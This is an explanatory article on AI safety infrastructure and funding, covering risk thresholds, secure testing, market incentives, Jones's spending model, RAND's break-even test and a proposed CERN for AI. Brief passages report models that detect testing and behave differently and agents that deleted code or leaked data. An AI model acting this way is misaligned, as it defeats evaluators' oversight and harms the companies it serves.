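# Large-scale infrastructure for AI safety: what it would require and how current investment compares

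## What AI safety infrastructure is and how to compare the money

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of this work is done in research projects, which eventually end. Safety infrastructure is the lasting capacity that successive projects can share for making AI safe and checking that it is. It includes institutions, trained staff, computing power, secure sites, testing tools, systems for reporting accidents, and equipment for verifying that companies or states keep their commitments. Aviation has long had similar infrastructure. Boeing and Airbus, for example, collaborate on safety information and standards even though they compete for orders.

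Most of the debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many researchers and officials argue that making them safe will take shared infrastructure on the scale of other large public projects, and that current spending falls far short. Whether they are right depends on what the infrastructure would include and whether the AI industry would pay for it on its own. The figures cited also need careful comparison, because they measure very different things.

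### What it consists of

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their list covers areas ranging from cyberattacks to child protection, and five needs recur in every area. One is internal to the companies, which need sound procedures for acting on warnings. The other four are agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testing, shared incident reporting, and hardware that can be used to verify that commitments are kept.

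A risk threshold is a test result, set in advance, that obliges a developer to act, for instance by adding safeguards or halting development. These tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers already have their own thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into "high" and "critical", Nvidia scored its models' risk from one to five, and xAI tied its limits to scores on public benchmarks. These scales can't be converted into one another and, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power, seldom set a numerical level of acceptable risk. With a common threshold, an outsider could judge whether a model had exceeded it without first choosing which developer's scale to use.

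Outside testing is difficult because developers and testers distrust each other. The developer wants to protect its model, which may have cost billions of dollars, and the tester wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train for them. A secure facility can in principle protect both by preventing the tester from copying the model and the developer from seeing which tests ran. The methods are known, but putting them into practice still requires a good deal of engineering and a decision about how much access each kind of test needs. At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits, and few outside checks on whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Tests also need continual maintenance, because some models now detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

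Incident reporting pools accounts of failures so that companies can learn from one another's accidents. California's SB 53 and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act both contain reporting provisions. A legal duty to report isn't enough, because somebody also has to receive the reports, compare them, investigate and publish the findings.

The hardware is the least familiar item. Chips with the right built-in tools can produce a trustworthy record of who is running what, where and at what scale. A technique called confidential computing hides the content of the work even from the data centre's owner, unless the user chooses to release a statement about it. Rival companies or states could then check each other's commitments without revealing their secrets. Engineers still have to make these tools efficient and install them in working data centres.

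All of this requires people and compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training, studying and running AI models. Both are scarce because the people who can test a frontier model could often help build one instead, and both kinds of work use the same chips. A developer divides its compute among customers, capability research (work meant to make models more able) and safety research (work meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm, or to detect when they might). Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that compute used for one of these is unavailable for the other two.

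### Why the market may supply too little

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI. Safety benefits everyone, including people who never use the product, but the company that takes a precaution pays for it. Each company and each country can therefore hope to benefit from the others' precautions without paying for its own. If enough of them do this, total investment falls below what they would collectively want.

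Some components of AI safety infrastructure are closer to public goods than others. A published test method is a public good in the strict sense, but a secure laboratory is not, since its owner can keep people out and its chips can serve only so many teams at once. The laboratory still benefits the public by lowering the chance of disaster for everyone. Some infrastructure could therefore be funded partly by fees, but a common risk threshold could not, because there is no way to charge everyone who benefits from it.

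Research is also hard to fund privately because its costs come up front and its results leak to competitors who paid nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds both problems in AI safety research and concludes that public grants remain essential. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the work is exceptionally hard and its returns uncertain, which makes it even less attractive than investing in a better product. Philanthropy has tried to fill the gap with limited funds. ARI wants Congress to fund the work and cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent. That project shows that public money can build a scientific resource the market would not have built, but it does not show whether safety research has the people and organisations to use a large sum well (its absorptive capacity).

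Competition makes matters worse, and Gan tries to estimate by how much. In the model, three AI companies pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Finishing early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but speed raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, and each company weighs only its own part of that loss. Racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise their combined value, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the risk falls by much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every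 company to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, up from an assumed 5 percent, without limiting speed would still leave a 53.6 percent probability of catastrophe.

These percentages are only as reliable as their inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the contest until the companies choose the research share that the example assumes. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no adjustment produces that choice. The companies in the model also cannot choose their safety effort, so Gan explains why a company would not slow down alone, and only by extension why it might do less safety work. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size because it depends on the winner keeping the prize while everyone shares the hazard.

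*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling up AI over the next five years. The frontier companies will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that money.

Public-good theory allows for an exception. An actor with enough resources and enough at stake may supply the good regardless of what others do, and Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers might treat AI safety this way. They also warn that talk of collective responsibility must not excuse the leading developers from their own. They note that some safety work also makes models more capable. A company has a selfish reason to fund that kind of work.

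### The case that customers, insurers and courts already reward safety

The main counterargument is that unsafe products lose money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build services on it. In its running example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers the reputational damage or the penalty, so it will pay for safer behaviour, either by training the model further on its own data or through the fee it pays the provider. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains at the others' expense by having fewer accidents.

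A provider's safety training benefits all its customers at once, but the provider negotiates a fee with each one separately and keeps only part of the value it creates. If customers pay by subscription, the share it keeps equals its bargaining power, so a provider that captures half of the gain will weigh only half of it when deciding how much to invest. Customers would be collectively better off if they paid for more safety training, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way to do so. Even a market that rewards safety can therefore leave the shared upstream layer underfunded. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider might help.

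*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) looks at the outside parties that can put a price on risk: insurers, auditors, large purchasers and investors. It draws a comparison with commercial property, where owners in areas prone to natural disasters put on new roofs to lower their insurance premiums after rates rose, without a regulator ordering it. AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, a sign that buyers already treat AI risk as business risk. Mills reports that many people, including President Trump, say civil or criminal liability will hold companies to making safe products.

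How far does this reach? Moreira Tomei and colleagues give a formula for what an AI investment is worth to a cautious investor:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns and λ the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Risk lowers a project's value, so investors have a financial reason to make it safer. But E(X) is a private return, and it includes harm to strangers only if somebody makes the company pay for that harm. Insurance and liability do this for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to compensate. They do it badly for a disaster that spreads across industries through one shared model. Moreira Tomei and colleagues raise this problem and do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Tsoy's model omits catastrophic risk.

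The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The market argument is strong for toxic answers, bad advice and other faults that paying customers notice, but weak for thresholds, verification hardware and research into rare disasters, which no customer is buying. The scientists who met in Singapore concluded that even for faults customers notice, market incentives had not been enough to prevent several prominent recent incidents that researchers had known for years how to avoid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a hybrid in which AI companies would have to buy insurance from a mutual they own together, which would in effect make them all pay into joint safety research.

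### Comparing sums

AI safety can look short of money or adequately funded, depending on which ratio is used. Four distinctions remove most of the confusion.

Yearly spending can't be compared directly with multi-year totals. Goldman Sachs's $7 trillion estimate averages about $1.4 trillion a year, so comparing the full figure with one year of a safety budget would make the ratio five times too large.

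A pledge is money promised, often over several years and with conditions, while a disbursement is money paid out. The distinction applies to technology companies as much as to governments and foundations. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $610 billion as of February and $725 billion as of the end of the first quarter. They spent $130 billion in that quarter.

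Some funding labels are broader than others. "AI safety" in the narrow sense means preventing serious harm. "Trustworthy AI" usually also includes privacy, fairness and everyday reliability, which are worth funding but are mostly separate from that goal. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a projection of $276 billion by 2030 for "AI de-risking", and counting all of that as safety funding would make the field look rich.

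Finally, research budgets differ from capital spending, which buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A research budget pays mostly for this year's salaries and computing time, while a data centre is used for many years, largely to serve customers.

Despite those cautions, capital spending is still a useful yardstick because it is large, public and updated every quarter. The table shows the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 in billions of dollars, first as The Decoder listed it after the first quarter and then as it stood at the end of October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

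| Company | After first quarter | End of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | up to 190 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 190 | about 170 |
| Meta | up to 145 | up to 145 |
| Together | about 725 | about 740 |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), which uses figures compiled by the Financial Times. Their plans for 2026 are about 80 percent higher. Part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more equipment, as Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez also counts up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. The $740 billion figure is better for comparison with 2025 because it covers the same companies.

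Accounting rules also affect reported capital spending, even when the buildings themselves stay the same. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) quotes Meta's finance chief as including repayments on certain leases in the company's figure. It quotes Microsoft's finance chief as expecting a change in the assumed life of its buildings to shift future leases into another category, which would affect its reported capital spending.

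The US centre, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $10 million. The four companies' planned spending of $740 billion is 74,000 times as much. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the centre's budget about every seven minutes. The federal testing effort is small beside the industry whose products it examines, and no plausible correction to the figures would change that.

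However, the ratio is a poor measure of how underfunded safety is. It compares spending on staff and tests with spending on buildings and chips, some of which isn't for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), a forecast for these four companies and Oracle, puts the share directly tied to AI at roughly 75 percent, which would bring the ratio down to about 1 to 55,000. A larger problem is that the ratio leaves out everything AI companies themselves spend on safety, along with spending by public bodies in every other country. Gan's model compares research with research, and assumes that a company at full speed puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research and 50 percent into capability research. Those shares are assumed rather than measured, but they give a ratio of 1 to 10, which differs from the first ratio by a factor of more than 7,000.

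A testing body doesn't need to cost as much as what it tests, just as a building inspector's salary doesn't need to match the price of the building. It is more useful to estimate how much the next $10 million would reduce risk, which can't be worked out from a ratio of budgets.

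## How much spending could be justified: Jones's model and RAND's break-even test

Another way to judge spending, besides comparing budgets, is to consider the harm it might prevent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the worst case, human extinction, and calculates the share of national income that Americans should give up to make it less likely. RAND, a US policy research organisation, asked what benefits would cover a fixed sum of $10 billion, without assuming a catastrophe.

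### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies judge safety rules using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not on the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is roughly the figure the agencies use.

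Jones values removing a 1 percent risk of death from AI at 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, and people can spread it over the time before the danger arrives. Over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones gives the figure as 5 percent, which would be about $1.5 trillion a year for the United States.

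The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Its result is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, which may be impossible at any level of spending.

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity while facing a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that a country has already accepted a large economic loss to limit a risk smaller than 1 percent, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

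### The model

In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption and an amount x spent on reducing the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. If humanity survives it, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) the probability of extinction after spending x, V the value of the remaining life and β a discount for the future. Spending is at its best level when another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. Jones rewrites this condition as

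s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on reducing the risk is s. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life divided by annual consumption per person is v. If remaining life is worth $10 million, v is about 180, since annual consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023. Jones considers it plausible that η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so s is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

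For more detailed results, Jones needs to specify how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Before any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. To choose α, Jones asks how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. The table shows the main assumptions. In the simulations, every value within a range is equally likely.

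| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

### The results

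At the baseline, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
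| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The best budget is largest when spending is moderately effective at reducing risk. Less effective spending achieves too little to justify a large budget, and more effective spending achieves most of the possible reduction with a small one.

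Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges above. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, and in 33 percent it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article on the work (Gilson, 2026). In the article, Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, could fund safety research. To raise $310 billion, the tax would have to bring in an amount equal to about 42 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year.

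*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, sets Jones's results beside an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. It concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.)

### Reworking the baseline by hand

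With Jones's formula for the risk, the best share s solves

e^(αs) = α × φδ₀ × v × (1 − s)²

If spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, α is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. The removable risk, φδ₀, is half of 1 percent, or 0.005. Jones lowers v from 180 to about 122 because a 40-year-old will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because people discount the future slightly. Multiplying α, φδ₀ and v gives 4.23. At s = 0.158, both sides of the equation equal about 3.0, which confirms the 15.8 percent.

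The size of the risk, the removable share and the value of a life affect the result only through their product, so halving any one of them gives the same figure, 8.3 percent. Of the changes Jones tests, counting a future generation raises the result most, and lowering the removable share to 20 percent reduces it most.

However, the calculation mixes units, which matters more than any of these assumptions. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income. A life worth 122 years of income is worth 12.2 decades of income, so the product should be 0.42 instead of 4.23. When the product is below 1, the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, and the best level of spending is zero.

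A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 each year for ten years costs about $88,000 a person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In Jones's opening calculation, removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth only $100,000.

With matching units, every case in the table above falls to zero except the one that counts a future generation, which falls to about 5 percent. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent needs the same correction. If 1 percent more spending lowers a 1 percent risk by one ten-thousandth of its size, each person's risk falls by one in a million, which is worth $10. That extra 1 percent is justified only if it costs no more than $10 a person, so the whole budget should be about $1,000 a person. This is 1.8 percent of a year's consumption, but people would pay it once,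 not every year. For 340 million Americans, it comes to $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over a decade.

The error is in the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the later published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, and Gilson reports the simulations' average of about 8 percent.

Very large spending can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher. The figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is correct for an extinction risk of 10 percent, and the figure for a 5 percent risk is 8.3 percent. If the other baseline assumptions hold, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and the best level reaches 1 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 2.6 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.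 Either estimate would support Jones's conclusion if it applied to the next decade, the period that the model covers. But the survey's questions weren't limited to that decade, so the answers may overstate the risk within it.

### How much risk money can remove

Jones assumes how effective the spending would be, and nobody has measured it. The baseline rests on a guess about what would happen if a country spent $31 trillion on AI safety in a year, which is an odd basis for estimating the value of the first few billion.

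The baseline may underestimate what small sums can achieve. On Jones's curve, $10 billion removes about one part in 9,000 of a 1 percent extinction risk. To justify that cost at $10 million a life, it would have to save 1,000 statistical lives among 340 million Americans, or remove about one part in 3,400 of the risk. It might well do that, since $10 billion is a hundred times what the world reportedly spent on AI safety in 2024. If the best projects are funded first, early spending reduces risk far more than the curve implies, and later spending reduces it less. A budget in the tens of billions would then be easier to defend than one in the hundreds of billions.

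Jones's model also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, although some safety research makes AI models more capable. It takes the development of AI as given, so society can buy protection but can't slow development down. But in Gan's model of three racing companies, a slower pace lowers the risk far more than devoting a larger share of compute to safety. If that is right, money alone may remove only a small share of the risk.

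Information security has a well-known result about spending against an uncertain loss. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published it in 2002. In their model, a company faces a security breach with probability p and would lose L if it happened. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z), and the company chooses z to maximise

(p − S(z))L − z

For the two broad families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss pL.

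Jones's curve obeys the same limit. Let k be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of spending prevents. When spending is a small part of income, the best budget as a fraction of the removable expected loss is

(ln k) / k

This fraction peaks at 1/e, when k is about 2.7. If k is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. If k is 100, the best budget is under 5 percent of the removable loss, because a small amount of spending removes most of the removable risk. At Jones's baseline, the removable loss is 0.5 percent of $10 million, or $50,000 a person. The best budget is therefore at most about $18,400 a person, or roughly 2 percent of GDP a year over a decade. The $88,000 in Jones's result is almost five times that limit, which is another sign of the mismatch in units.

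Whether the limit applies to AI safety in practice depends on how returns diminish. Jan Willemson, a computer scientist, showed in 2006 that the best budget can be half of the expected loss even when Gordon and Loeb's conditions are met. With slightly looser conditions, it can come close to the whole expected loss. This can happen if each dollar reduces the risk almost as much as the one before until the risk is gone, or if money achieves nothing until a project is complete. Some safety infrastructure may be like that. For example, equipment for checking an international agreement is of limited use if it covers only half of the world's large data centres, because anyone breaking the agreement can use the other half.

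Gordon and Loeb wrote about a company protecting its own information. For AI, the loss must also include the harm to everyone else.

### The comparison with global health

Some critics on the EA Forum object that other ways of saving lives are much cheaper. The best global health charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars, compared with the $10 million in Jones's calculation. At $5,000 a life, $310 billion would save 62 million people. The charities couldn't save lives that cheaply on such a scale, because only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, but their cost per life would still be far below $10 million.

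The usual reply is that the two figures measure different things. Willingness to pay is what a population would give up to make itself safer, and US agencies already use the $10 million figure for road safety and pollution. Donors use cost per life saved to find where the next dollar will do the most good. A government that rejected AI safety spending because malaria nets save lives for less money would also have to reject most of its own safety rules.

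This reply works for governments, but a donor who can give to either cause still has to compare them. At $5,000 a life, $10 billion would save 2 million people. To match that, AI safety spending would have to lower the risk of death for all 8 billion people by 0.025 percentage points, or one-fortieth of a 1 percent extinction risk. That is about 85 times the reduction a US agency would need to justify spending the same amount. Safety work might pass this test, but only if it is very effective.

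### RAND's break-even test

RAND's March 2026 study tests a single proposal, a $10 billion national research programme on the trustworthiness, safety and security of AI, rather than trying to find the best budget. According to a description reposted in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study used break-even analysis to see whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

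An ordinary cost-benefit study estimates what a programme would achieve and compares that with its cost. A break-even analysis starts from the cost and works out what the programme would have to achieve. In its simplest form,

r = C / L

where C is the cost, L the losses expected without the programme and r the fraction of those losses that it must prevent. The following sums are illustrations and not RAND's estimates. If AI accidents and misuse would otherwise cost the country $100 billion, a $10 billion programme must prevent a tenth of the damage. If they would cost $1 trillion, it must prevent a hundredth, and if they would cost only $20 billion, it must prevent half. A programme could also pay for itself by making AI reliable enough for more people to use. Ten billion dollars is about 0.03 percent of US GDP, so a rise of that size in output, lasting one year, would cover the cost.

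The method suits a subject in which nobody knows the effect of research in advance. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on what the programme would need to accomplish, and then argue about whether it could. In October 2025, RAND published a report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger with a similar logic, on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. They used past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recalls that the costs of these incidents ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more.

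All of those incidents fall well short of a national catastrophe, but Jackson expects them to happen often enough for the losses to add up. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody can foresee and leave little time to correct them. Companies are now putting AI agents into many such systems. Jackson points to agents that have deleted companies' code or leaked sensitive information, and to a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Preventing ten accidents that would each cost $1 billion would cover the cost of a $10 billion programme.

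A programme may fail to reach even a low break-even value. Research lowers losses only if companies adopt its results, and preventing even 1 percent of all AI damage could be difficult. The programme should also get credit only for preventing harm that companies would not have prevented anyway, and Tsoy's model suggests that they have good reason to prevent many of the everyday faults that cost them customers. Because trustworthiness includes everyday reliability, a programme could also pass the test without doing much about the most dangerous failures.

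### Why the two answers differ

Jones's lower figure of $310 billion a year is 31 times RAND's $10 billion, even if the United States spent RAND's sum every year. Most of the difference comes from the harm that each counts. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance that every American dies is an expected loss of $34 trillion, equal to the loss from 34,000 accidents costing $1 billion each.

Jones also looks for the best possible budget, while RAND checks only whether one particular budget could be worth its cost. A $10 billion budget could pass RAND's test even though $100 billion might be better still, or $5 billion might achieve nearly as much. Even $10 billion is about three times the $3.3 billion that the federal government invested in all non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

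The rest of the gap comes from the mismatched units. With the correction, Jones's rough estimate falls to about $34 billion a year, which would be only a little more than three times RAND's sum if that were also annual. A programme of RAND's size could pay for itself by preventing ordinary accidents. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year would be justified only if the risk of extinction within about a decade were several percent and there were good reason to think that money could remove much of it.

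## A CERN for AI: the proposal for a European public laboratory

One way to spend billions on AI safety is to build a public research laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that no single country could afford, and its member states still pay for it jointly. A "CERN for AI" would likewise pool public money to buy chips and hire researchers.

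The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) argued that Europe had too little computing power to develop advanced AI of its own. The EU's shared supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) added a design for the institution.

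The 2024 plan lists nine features: several lines of research at once, enough computing power to compete, strong leadership, accountable governance, layered security, private partners, one main site for staff with separate sites for chips, openness to countries outside the EU, and a way to share the benefits. The laboratory's main task would be to make AI trustworthy, a broader aim than preventing serious harm.

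### How the laboratory would work

Juijn and colleagues think that AI companies mostly copy one another's methods and avoid research that is likely to fail. The laboratory would run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches. One might try to prove mathematically that a system can't exceed set limits, and another might study interpretability, which means trying to work out what happens inside a model. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of about 10 percent if the successes were important enough.

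Programme directors would have unusual freedom, as they do at DARPA, the US defence research agency. They would spend three months defending a proposal before experts and then have five to seven years to carry it out. Most programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. Sensitive work, such as research on cyberattacks, would stay with in-house teams under stricter security.

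At least 25 percent of spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, including interpretability and reliability. The rest, up to three times as much, could pay for building large models, applying them in fields such as medicine, and designing hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues want this minimum because spending might otherwise shift towards quick commercial results. A quarter of the planned budget would be about €2.6 billion a year, roughly 30 times what the world reportedly spent on AI safety in 2024.

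A board with one political representative from each member country would control the laboratory. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid, whereas CERN gives every member state one vote. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. One would check that the research still served the laboratory's mission, and the other would advise on whether to enlarge or release a model. An executive director would handle daily operations.

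The political board would make the final decision on major releases. This creates a conflict of interest, because the laboratory would license its models and its member countries might share the income. The expert boards could publish parts of their audits, but they couldn't block a release that the member countries wanted.

The founding members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. Petropoulos and colleagues favour making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money and set its own salaries.

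### What it would cost

Juijn and colleagues estimate the cost at €30 to 35 billion over three years. Their detailed budget comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Main assumption | Cost, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 | 13 |
| Network equipment | 28% and 15% on top of the chip price | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.5 |
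| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
| Other operations | Lump sum | 1 |

Two of these figures don't match their assumptions. The budget assumes that the chips run at 80 percent of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add 25 percent to their power use. The average draw would then be 470 megawatts, and the electricity would cost about €0.9 billion over three years rather than €1.5 billion. Network equipment at 43 percent of the chip price would cost €5.6 billion rather than €5 billion. The two errors cancel out, so the total is still about €31.5 billion.

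The laboratory would cost an average of €10.5 billion a year over three years, seven or eight times CERN's annual budget of around 1.3 billion Swiss francs (roughly €1.4 billion).

Building and equipping the laboratory would cost about €24.5 billion. After the three years that the average covers, keeping it the same size would cost about €7 billion a year, five times CERN's budget. Running costs would account for €2.3 billion of that, and the cost of the buildings, spread over 20 years, for €0.3 billion. The other €4.5 billion is the annual cost of replacing the chips and network every four years, the average life of an AI chip according to Petropoulos and colleagues. CERN's largest accelerator, by contrast, first ran in 2008 and is still in use.

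Prices have changed since 2024. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher memory chip prices, which implies that its costs rose by about 15 percent. If the laboratory's construction and equipment costs rose by as much, the same budget would buy about 174,000 GB200 units instead of 200,000.

The EU's July 2026 call for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres with public and private funding, allows a newer price comparison. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, four sites must eventually have at least three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI Factory (the EU's name for its smaller AI computing centres), and three sites must have at least four times as many. If the benchmark is Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the seven sites would need at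 least 576,000 chips in total. The expected investment is €30 billion, or about €52,000 a chip. CFG's plan allows about €61,000 a chip for construction and equipment, counting each GB200 unit as two chips. On this rough comparison, the plan's hardware budget still looks realistic.

But the same hardware would no longer let the laboratory match the leading companies. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 units so that it would be competitive by 2026. When they wrote in 2024, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on capital investment, and the laboratory's budget would have covered nearly two quarters of that spending. At Microsoft's planned rate for 2026, it would cover less than one. The plan's prices also imply that a one-gigawatt site would cost about €52 billion, more than the laboratory's entire budget. Newer chips provide more computing power for the money, but the companies can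 buy them too.

### Three different projects with one name

The right size depends on the laboratory's purpose. CFG wants it to make Europe more competitive and AI more trustworthy. Competing with the leading companies means keeping up with their spending, so €30 billion would be only a first instalment. Juijn and colleagues cite European proposals that would cost between €25 billion and €110 billion.

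A laboratory devoted only to safety could be much smaller because it wouldn't need to build the most capable models. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports that some supporters prefer this version, which could produce tests, auditing tools and datasets for everyone to use. One-fifth of CFG's plan would provide one computing site and 600 staff for €6.3 billion over three years, or €2.1 billion a year, about one and a half times CERN's annual budget. Juijn and colleagues thought in 2024 that a site of this size could train models comparable to those leading companies were then developing, so it would probably be ample for many safety experiments.

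However, a safety laboratory would need access to models built by others. Researchers can learn a good deal from models that anyone can download, but some dangers may appear only in the most capable ones, which companies keep to themselves. Funding alone would not give the laboratory access to those models. Companies would have to agree to provide it, or the law would have to require it.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, makes a far more ambitious proposal. Companies and countries would gradually merge their most advanced work into one civilian project. They would first cooperate on secure chips and data centres, then pool safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until after these steps to combine their computing power and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would share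 its benefits around the world.

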